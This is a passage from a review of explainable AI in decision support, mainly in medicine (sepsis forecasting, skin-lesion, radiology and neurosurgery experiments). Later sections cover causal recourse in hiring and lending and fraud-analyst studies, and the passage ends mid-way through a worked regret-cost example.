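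Suppose the patient with a 40% risk is missing two results, lactate and white-cell count, and each is equally likely to be high or low. Lactate would move the risk up or down by 16 percentage points, and the white-cell count would independently move it by 12. The four possible forecasts are 68%, 44%, 36% and 12%, which have a standard deviation of 20 points. Measuring lactate would reduce the standard deviation to 12 points, while measuring the white-cell count would reduce it to only 16, so SepsisLab would recommend measuring lactate first.

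On past intensive-care records, the main model had an AUC of 0.79 when Zhang and colleagues deleted all the laboratory results, 0.90 when they included them all, and 0.89 when they included only the recommended tests, which made up 9.6% of the total. These figures don't compare the recommended tests with the ones a doctor would have ordered anyway.

The test that most reduces uncertainty may make no difference to treatment. If the doctors give antibiotics at any risk above 10%, all four forecasts in the example lead to antibiotics, so neither test affects the decision. If their threshold is 50%, the lactate result matters, since a high value raises the average forecast to 56% and a low value cuts it to 24%. Ranking tests by how much they would improve decisions, as in the decision-theoretic account of an explanation's value, would take this into account. It could also include the cost of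 each test and the wait for its result, both of which SepsisLab's ranking leaves out.

A narrower forecast can still be wrong. SepsisLab measures uncertainty due to missing test results, but the model may be inaccurate for patients like this one. Ordering more tests could then make a wrong forecast look more certain.

Zhang and colleagues showed the prototype to the same six clinicians, using ten patients' records. All six liked the test recommendations and said they would use them. This is encouraging evidence about the design, but the clinicians' complaints had shaped it, and nobody measured whether they diagnosed sepsis sooner or more accurately.

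### Evidence for and against each possible diagnosis

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further and proposes that decision aids stop giving experts a recommendation and defending it. He imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always announces an answer and argues for it. Prudence asks what you are considering, then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision aids to behave like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

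In his example, a physician examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The software highlights the three most likely, and the physician chooses which to explore. The lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding are evidence for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of color are evidence against it. The physician can then look at the evidence for melanoma in the same way.

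An ordinary explanation tells the physician why the model gave its diagnosis, whereas this display addresses what might be causing the patient's symptoms. It should therefore be judged partly against medical facts, such as whether bleeding really is more common in basal cell carcinoma than in the alternatives. One way to calculate such evidence is

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)],

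where *h* is the hypothesis and *e* the finding. If 40% of lesions of one type bleed but only 10% of the others do, bleeding is four times as likely under the hypothesis, and the weight is positive. A finding that is less likely under the hypothesis has a negative weight. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that applies this approach to skin-cancer images.

For the sepsis patient, the three approaches might produce these displays.

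| Display | What the physician sees | Next step it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Top features | "Risk 40%: fast heart rate +9, fever +7, age +5" | None in particular |
| Recommended test | "Measuring lactate would narrow this forecast most" | Order lactate |
| Evidence by hypothesis | "For sepsis: fast heart rate, fever. Against: normal breathing rate" | Compare sepsis with other causes |

Miller draws on research into how experts think, including a study of anesthesiology residents. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best decisions came from residents who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A display that shows only reasons for the model's answer gives them little help in doing that.

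In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the approach in experiments. Participants who saw evidence for and against the hypotheses made more accurate decisions than those who got a recommendation or only an explanation, and they relied less on the AI. Compared with participants who got a recommendation, they were also slightly more likely to reject the AI's help when it was right.

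That last result matters most when the model is much better than the expert, as MAI-DxO was on the very hard cases in Microsoft's study. Hiding its diagnosis to protect the physicians' independence could cause more wrong answers than it prevented. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best choice for some decisions, such as those made at large scale. He intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

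An emergency physician with a possible sepsis case may not have that time. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed reported more than 20 interruptions an hour. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also notes that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster. But they were choosing between imaginary friends, and people don't always prefer the help that most improves their decisions.

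### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians made similar points about time and next steps in earlier interviews. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency medicine clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. Those in intensive care imagined receiving an alert that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest they had not suspected.

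The clinicians wanted to know which features had led to the alert, so they could compare the model's reasons with their own judgment. They also wanted a measure of how certain the model was, and those in intensive care wanted to see what had changed in the patient's condition. Similar past cases seemed useful for working out a diagnosis, but not in an emergency. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that when time is very short, counterfactuals and examples of similar patients would only overload the clinician.

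One proposed criterion for clinical explanations is "potential actionability", which means that an explanation should inform what happens next, whether that is checking on the patient, ordering a test or starting treatment. Highlighting a patient's age, for instance, doesn't help if clinicians would do the same thing for patients of every age, even if age is an important feature.

For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians in several specialties and showed them a simple example of feature scores, a counterfactual and a set of readable rules. The interviews suggested that the simplicity of feature scores, which researchers often praise, can make them hard to believe. The clinicians also emphasized learning about the model's background, not only its individual predictions. Such conversations are rare in this field. Röber and colleagues cite a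 review of 512 papers on explainable AI, of which almost 60% had no evaluation and only 8% had a qualitative evaluation with domain experts.

Interviews work well for finding out why a tool goes unused, but they can't reliably show which explanation leads to better care. The Toronto clinicians asked to see the most important features. Epic's module already provided something similar, and it made no difference to the staff Zhang and colleagues interviewed, although its poor placement may be the reason. Most of the Toronto clinicians also already knew about medical AI research, so their requests may not be typical.

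### Changing the score without changing the outcome

An accurate explanation of a model can still be a bad guide to action. Suppose the sepsis patient's risk score is 40%, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would be 25% if the patient's temperature were normal. A drug that lowers fever would bring the score down to 25%, but the infection would remain and the staff would lose one of its warning signs.

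The explanation in this example is perfectly faithful, so more transparency about the model wouldn't prevent the mistake. Fever predicts sepsis because infection causes the fever. To choose a treatment, a physician needs to know how it would affect the patient, and a model trained to predict outcomes from records generally can't provide that. The pneumonia model had the same limitation, since the low risk it predicted for asthmatic patients reflected the intensive care they received.

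SepsisLab's recommendations mostly avoid this problem because measuring a patient's lactate doesn't change it. The display shows how the forecast might change once doctors have more information. But some of the clinicians who tried the prototype suggested extending it to show the effects of possible treatments, which would require evidence about what the treatments cause. In past records, the sickest patients often get the strongest treatment, so a purely predictive model might associate that treatment with death and make it look harmful.

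A physician would probably recognize the mistake with the fever drug, but a rejected applicant is less likely to spot bad advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance (changing the model's decision) from improvement (changing the condition the model is meant to predict). They simulated a hiring model that predicted programming skill from causes of skill, such as a degree, and signs of it, such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Under standard counterfactual methods, the only advice applicants received was to improve their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more contributions. This got them accepted, but almost none became better programmers.

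König and colleagues' own method recommended that applicants get a degree or gain experience. Following this advice took more work, but it improved their skills, and other models with similar accuracy also accepted them. Those models were unlikely to accept applicants who had only polished their profiles. The simulations supplied the method with the correct causal relationships, which real employers and lenders rarely know.

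In lending, such advice can undermine the model itself. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, consider borrowers who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. In their mathematical model, the recommended action gives the largest gain in score after subtracting a penalty for effort, which grows with the square of the change.

Suppose a lender adds 3 points to a borrower's score for each new account and 2 points for each $1,000 of debt paid off, and making *n* changes of either kind takes effort worth *n*²/2 points. The borrower's best plan is to open three accounts and pay off $2,000, which raises the score by 9 + 4 = 13 points. If new accounts don't improve the borrower's ability to repay, only 4 of those points reflect a real improvement.

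Once many borrowers do this, the number of accounts predicts repayment less accurately. The lender retrains the model and gives accounts less weight, so the next person who follows the old advice may be refused. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have already followed its advice. In experiments with credit data, they found that accounting for causes when designing the model reduced the incentive to game it.

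Applicants sometimes want to challenge a decision rather than change themselves, and for that they need an explanation that is true of the model. König and colleagues give the example of someone who is refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might get them in, but it would hide the reason for the refusal. König and colleagues suggest showing the person that their predicted risk would have been lower with a different country of origin. The person can't change where they come from, but the explanation gives them grounds for a complaint.

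### Curiosity without a planned use

David Bau (2025) wrote *In Defense of Curiosity* in response to researcher Neel Nanda's call for "pragmatic interpretability". He objects to making practical use the main aim of research on how models work. Bau points out that the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were already making a very useful product, spectacles, in 1600. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope, which impressed the Venetian senate because it could show distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Someone who judged telescopes only by their use to the navy would have seen no reason to study the sky with one.

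Orgad and colleagues reply that exploratory work remains necessary and that they don't expect every study to have an immediate use, but they want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's side, also accepts projects that begin with curiosity if the researchers later check their findings on a measurable task. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that such tasks keep researchers from fooling themselves, and that even true insights aren't necessarily useful.

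The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, and it has little bearing on what a physician should see. Bau defends researchers' freedom to study questions whose value nobody can predict. A hospital choosing a display for its emergency department has a specific decision in mind and patients who could be harmed, so it can reasonably ask for evidence that the display helps. Like Orgad and colleagues, Bau praises a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, who could then use them.

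### Action without improvement

A more serious problem for the actionability view is that an explanation can lead people to act without doing any good. When Zhang and colleagues asked about SepsisLab's recommendations, one physician said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". Ordering the labs fits the definition because it is a concrete action the physician might not otherwise have taken, but it could also be a sign of the over-dependence that they list among the system's risks.

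Suppose a hospital adds test recommendations to its sepsis alerts, and the share of alerts followed by a lactate test rises from 40% to 90%. If the same patients get antibiotics at the same time as before, the recommendations have added blood draws and laboratory bills without improving care. Explanations can also change how experts feel about a decision without improving it. Miller cites research in which people became overconfident after engaging with explanations, and an experiment in which this happened even when the explanations contained no useful information.

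Orgad and colleagues can answer that such a system would rate high on concreteness but low on validation, which requires evidence of meaningful outcomes. This is a good answer, but it brings their standard for experts very close to helpfulness. To show that patients do better, the hospital will need to compare physicians who see only the forecast with physicians who also see the recommended test, and count the cost of the extra tests.

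The actionability view still improves that comparison because researchers must say in advance which action they expect to change. In the sepsis example, they could record whether physicians ordered the recommended test, whether the result changed the treatment, and whether patients recovered. If recovery rates didn't improve, these records would help show whether physicians had ignored the recommendation, ordered tests that made no difference to treatment, or changed the treatment without benefit.

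## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

In several recent experiments, researchers gave clinicians a model's prediction, with or without an explanation, and counted their correct diagnoses. The prediction alone often helps a great deal, so the most informative experiments include a group that sees only the prediction.

### Primary care physicians and skin disease

Xu and colleagues published their skin-photograph experiment in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. Each of the 153 primary care physicians diagnosed 12 photographs twice, once with the AI's help and once without. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one of the four displays, so about 38 physicians used each. They chose the photographs so that the classifier would be right about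 79% of the time.

The task was very hard, and without help the physicians' first answer was correct in 11.5% of cases. The prediction and its confidence figure alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, while the prediction with GPT-4V's written rationale raised it by 17.7 points. The gains with heat maps and similar images were between these two.

Clinicians performed 8.1 points worse on average with the rationale than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the rationale to 4.4 points better. The experiment doesn't establish that the rationale hurt performance, but it makes a large benefit unlikely. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. This is true of the averages, but readers could easily take it as a firmer finding than it is.

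Even when the physicians saw the classifier's prediction without an explanation, their first answer was right only about 37% of the time, less than half as often as the classifier's. Their main mistake was following the classifier too little. A good explanation might have persuaded them to accept more of its correct diagnoses, but none of the three explanations did so better than the confidence figure alone.

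The rationale may have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the rationale. This could matter in a clinic, where a physician who doubts their diagnosis can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Part of the improvement may come from the classifier's prediction, since the unaided physicians saw neither the prediction nor the rationale. But when the classifier was wrong, physicians' confidence still correlated with their accuracy if they saw the rationale, while the other displays weakened the correlation.

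When the classifier was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. Accuracy may also have changed little because it was already low. The classifier was wrong on two or three of each physician's 12 cases. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time would get about 0.3 of those cases right unaided, so bad advice could lower accuracy very little. A better test would use cases that physicians usually diagnose correctly. Xu and colleagues have some evidence that expertise protects people from bad advice, because 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

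In a separate experiment, 623 laypeople tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and were right 69.7% of the time without help. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
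| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written rationale has the highest overall figure only because the classifier was right on 10 of every 12 images. Compared with the bare prediction, the rationale raised the figure by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, the two displays would be equally good at a classifier accuracy of about 58%, and the rationale would be worse below that. The rationale made laypeople follow the classifier more but didn't help them tell good advice from bad, which the overall figure alone would not show.

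None of these results shows what effect a faithful written explanation would have, because GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's internals. The Grad-CAM heat maps drew on those internals, but physicians who saw the maps also gained less than those who saw the prediction alone.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favorable result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience each typed in a diagnosis for 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

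One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

- a standard answer, which gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each;
- a chain-of-thought, which set out the reasoning step by step before concluding.

Radiologists who saw the chain-of-thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer. The standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the differential diagnosis by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

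However, the different formats also changed the advice, because asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases (80%) with chain-of-thought and on 15 (75%) with the standard answer. If the two sets of advice differed on only one case, that case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought as with the standard answer. For a radiologist with an 80% chance of being right, that would raise the chance to about 87%.

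Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with chain-of-thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the standard answer and 77.6% without AI. The chain-of-thought had no significant effect. This is a cleaner comparison because every group received equally good advice, but it uses fewer cases, so it could miss a real difference.

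Other adjustments weakened the result. When Spitzer and colleagues accounted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the lead over the standard answer was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081). When they accounted for decision time and the length of the texts, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. Adjusting for decision time may go too far, because an explanation could help partly by making radiologists spend longer on a case.

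The standard answer also included slightly more than a prediction. It averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case, while the chain-of-thought averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with a longer one.

Spitzer and colleagues think chain-of-thought works by helping radiologists recognize the model's errors. Their data support this only in comparison with the differential diagnosis.

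| Format | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain-of-thought | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.) Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with chain-of-thought as with the standard answer. They did better with chain-of-thought because they received more correct diagnoses and accepted more of them. This benefits patients, but the results offer little support to a hospital that wants explanations mainly to protect against the model's errors.

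The benefit also didn't depend on faithfulness, because a radiologist can check a statement about a liver mass against the scan whether or not the mass influenced GPT-4.

The differential diagnosis performed surprisingly badly, given that doctors routinely think this way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. This is a reason for caution about Miller's evaluative AI, but it doesn't test that approach directly, because GPT-4 still ranked one condition first, and its first choice was correct in only 65% of cases.

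### Dermatologists and neurosurgeons

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images of moles, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists diagnosed the images first with only a classifier's predictions, then again with explanations that named typical characteristics of melanomas or harmless moles and outlined the matching regions. Eye-tracking equipment recorded where they looked.

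With explanations, the dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an extra image classified correctly per dermatologist. 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 worse and 22 the same. Among the 25 people tested with a dedicated eye-tracking device instead of a webcam, the increase from 84.0% to 86.3% was not significant.

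The order of the two phases is a more serious problem. All the dermatologists saw the explanations second, after examining each mole once, and a second look alone might have improved their accuracy. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before, citing research in radiology. But the dermatologists could also have benefited from practice with the task and the classifier. Giving half of them the explanations first would have shown how much of the gain came from repetition.

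An earlier study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust but didn't significantly increase their accuracy. Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons for the different results. Participants in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The classifier was less accurate, and the display included low-confidence explanations, whereas the newer study's display showed only the explanation with the highest confidence.

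The newer classifier is also less transparent, because dermatologists can no longer check its diagnosis by counting the characteristics it detected. It outputs the diagnosis and the characteristics separately, which let the researchers improve its accuracy by training it on images without labeled characteristics. Dermatologists' decisions improved with this classifier. Too much else changed between the studies to attribute the improvement to the lower transparency, but the improvement didn't require the more transparent design.

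The eye-tracking data show that explanations take effort to use. When dermatologists agreed with the classifier, their eyes stopped on an average of 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the figures were 19.6 and 22.7. Dermatologists examined disputed cases more closely even without explanations.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment that separated the effects of prediction and explanation more clearly. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded brain tumors on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The prediction added 5.2 points and the heat map another 0.8, or one extra correct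 scan for every five surgeons. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

The model was 88.0% accurate, so a surgeon who copied its predictions would have done about as well. When surgeons changed a decision after seeing the heat map, they changed it to a wrong answer 31% of the time. The researchers had selected the heat-map method, SmoothGrad, from 16 candidates by testing how faithfully each described the model. Choosing the explanation for its faithfulness didn't measurably improve the surgeons' decisions.

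### What reviews of many experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports a broader test, a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size is one comparison of performance, and many experiments contributed several because they tested more than one condition.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Showing an explanation made no significant difference to these results. This last finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the analysis compares different experiments with different tasks and participants, from doctors to online workers. The analysis also covers only work published between January 2020 and June 2023, when language models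 rarely wrote the explanations.

Reviews limited to medicine report more positive results. Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, and classified 23 of them as showing a positive effect. One of the 23 is the study of neurosurgeons, for which they cite the full increase from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of it came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Their criteria allow a comparison with clinicians who had no AI at all, so a hospital can't use the total of 23 to judge how often explanations helped.

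Most of the studies they reviewed were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In 20 of the 22 studies that measured perceived usefulness, clinicians said the explanations were useful. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made the problem worse, and the other two had mixed or null results.

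Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. Of these 53, 38 reported benefits and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding to clinicians' mental workload or encouraging them to rely too much on the AI. They caution against treating their counts of positive studies as estimates of how well the combination of clinician and AI works, because the studies measured such different outcomes.

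Experiments in working hospitals are rare. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in an emergency department, where 45 physicians saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays during the Covid pandemic. The physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another study, of narrowed neck arteries, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis at three centers. Together, these studies show that results from simulated cases may not carry over to routine care, where physicians have other evidence and less time.

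### Why the results differ

The four experiments that compared a prediction with an explained prediction produced quite different results. Changes are in percentage points.

| Participants and explanation | Accuracy of the AI's advice | Change from the prediction | Further change from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians, written rationale | 79% | +25.8 | −8.1 (not significant) |
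| Radiologists, chain-of-thought | 75%, or 80% with explanation | +5.0 (not significant) | +7.2 (partly due to better advice) |
| Dermatologists, named characteristics | 86.5% in testing | Not measured | +2.8 (always shown second) |
| Neurosurgeons, heat map | 88% | +5.2 | +0.8 (not significant) |

One likely reason is the clinicians' skill at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. People identifying birds scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55%, the AI again 73% and the two together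 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

This could explain why written reasons helped the radiologists more than the primary care physicians. The radiologists were working in their own specialty and could compare GPT-4's reasons with what they saw on the scan. The physicians usually couldn't name the skin disease, so they could not easily judge whether a description of its color and border supported the diagnosis.

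The people who gain most from a prediction may therefore be the least able to use an explanation. *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox*, an article on a 2026 study by Schramm and colleagues in *Radiology*, reports that less experienced readers gained more than neuroradiologists from a language model's help, though they remained less accurate. However, Chanda and colleagues found no relation between dermatologists' years of experience and how much explanations helped them. Their earlier study did find a relation, but it measured experience by how regularly dermatologists used the magnifying technique.

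What an explanation has to achieve also depends on how accurate the advice is. If the AI is usually right and the clinician usually isn't, as with the skin photographs, the most useful explanation persuades the clinician to accept the diagnosis, but persuasion does harm when the AI is often wrong. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tool that was right 84% of the time narrowed the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin, while one that was right 47% of the time widened it.

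The language models in these experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-4V, date from 2023, and their successors are far better at diagnosis. With a more accurate model, clinicians have fewer errors to catch and more to gain from accepting its advice, so a persuasive explanation could look better in a new trial. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiments with current models and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

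The form of the explanation also seems to matter, though the evidence for any particular form is thin. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases, counterfactuals and named medical features show more promise than heat maps. In one study of 16 clinicians, seeing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But their strongest evidence for counterfactual images comes from 118 people who weren't medical experts, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations led to less accurate diagnoses than the simplest AI display did.

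In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text. They had 22 general practitioners diagnose 40 lung cases each. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, but the physicians took longest with flowcharts, found decision trees the least demanding, and trusted highlighted text the most.

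The differences in time count toward helpfulness. The experiment couldn't reveal much about accuracy, because physicians chose from only three answers and were right more than 95% of the time. It also had no prediction-only arm, so it doesn't show whether any of the four formats was better than no explanation.

Another reason for disappointing results may be that participants rarely learn whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answer after each case in at least some conditions. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases with no practice.

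When people received explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. The difference makes sense because a radiologist who learns which diagnoses were wrong can begin to notice what the explanations for them have in common, whereas one who never finds out can judge an explanation only by how plausible it seems.

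Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback, and only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Feedback in medicine is also often slow or missing, for example when a patient never has a biopsy.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Clinicians may also use an explanation differently if they have already made a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues tested this by having half the participants diagnose each photograph before seeing the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer first, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the AI's answer hidden.

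After both rounds, accuracy did not differ significantly between people who decided before seeing the AI and those who saw it first. For physicians, the estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 9.1 points in one direction to 5.0 in the other. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians decide first, because seeing the AI first appeared to make people defer to it more. Among physicians who saw written rationales, where the effect was largest, the share classified as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

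There are two reasons to be cautious about that finding. First, the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, so each group had about 19 people, and a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to about four physicians. Second, Xu and colleagues classified physicians as deferential if all their correct answers were on cases where the AI was right, but on cases this difficult, a physician could fit that description while ignoring the AI. Someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case would miss both of two cases 78% of the time. This flaw in the definition may also partly explain why deferential physicians did worse without AI, since less skilled physicians are more likely to miss every case that the AI also misses.

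Some evidence also supports showing the AI's answer early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterward. Doctors who have already settled on a diagnosis may dismiss a new suggestion. In the skin experiment, ignoring the classifier was a worse mistake than trusting it too much, because it was right far more often than the physicians.

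Zewe describes a possible compromise, in which the clinician enters a diagnosis before the software suggests other conditions to consider. This would preserve the clinician's independent judgment and still bring up diseases they hadn't thought of. Xu and colleagues didn't test this version, and their experiment found no improvement in accuracy. An emergency department would have to weigh any improvement against the added step of entering a diagnosis first in every case.

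## Whether explanations improve decisions in fraud review and lending

Fraud review is a good setting for testing explanations because merchants usually find out which payments were fraudulent and can calculate the cost of each mistake. Researchers ran two experiments with the same online merchant, fraud model and three professional analysts. They got opposite results on whether the model's score makes analysts more accurate, and they found no benefit from explanations in the later experiment.

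### A test with half the payments fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at the financial start-up Feedzai, ran the earlier experiment in three stages. In the first, the analysts saw only the details of each payment. The second added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees. Each listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The analysts could only approve or decline each payment.

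Half of the payments were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 50% of the time. The last column below shows what accuracy would be in a queue with the real fraud rate of 15%, assuming analysts would catch the same share of fraud and block the same share of legitimate payments.

| Display | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per payment | Accuracy at 15% fraud |
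|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77.0% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78.1% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79.5% |

Seeing the model's score made analysts faster but cut their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Explanations recovered between 5.5 and 8.7 of those points, so analysts were still most accurate when they saw nothing from the model. Jesus and colleagues, who ran the study, reported that the gain from explanations was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. Analysts reviewed only 200 payments with the score alone and 300 with each type of explanation, so a rough 95% range for SHAP's accuracy gain over the score alone runs from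 about zero to 18 points.

That last result depends on the mix of payments. In the recalculated column, all three explanation displays do better than the details alone. Analysts who expect little fraud approve most payments, which is sensible in their usual work but leads to many mistakes when half the queue is fraudulent.

The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5% of the features they listed for a payment, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53%. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations. Yet the analysts' accuracy didn't differ significantly between methods. The content of the reasons may therefore not matter much, though a test this small could also have missed a difference.

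### The price of each mistake

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, following their four requirements for a sound test. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, and analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. With each display, the analysts reviewed 500 payments they had not seen before. Two placebo displays listed random or irrelevant features.

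The researchers scored these decisions by percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

regret = [(β + δλ) × *B* + α × *F*] / [(1 + λ) × *L*].

*B* is the total value of the legitimate payments an analyst blocks, *F* the value of the frauds the analyst approves, and *L* the value of all the legitimate payments. The Greek letters stand for the merchant's circumstances:

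- λ = 3 means that a customer's future purchases are worth three times the current one.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a blocked customer gives up on the purchase instead of paying another way.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that a blocked customer never returns.
- α = 3 is the cost of an approved fraud, as a multiple of its value.

Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, eight legitimate and two fraudulent. Each legitimate sale is worth $400 including future purchases, so perfect decisions would bring in $3,200. The analyst blocks one legitimate payment, which loses 0.5 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $80, and approves one fraud, which loses $300. Regret is $380/$3,200, or 11.9%.

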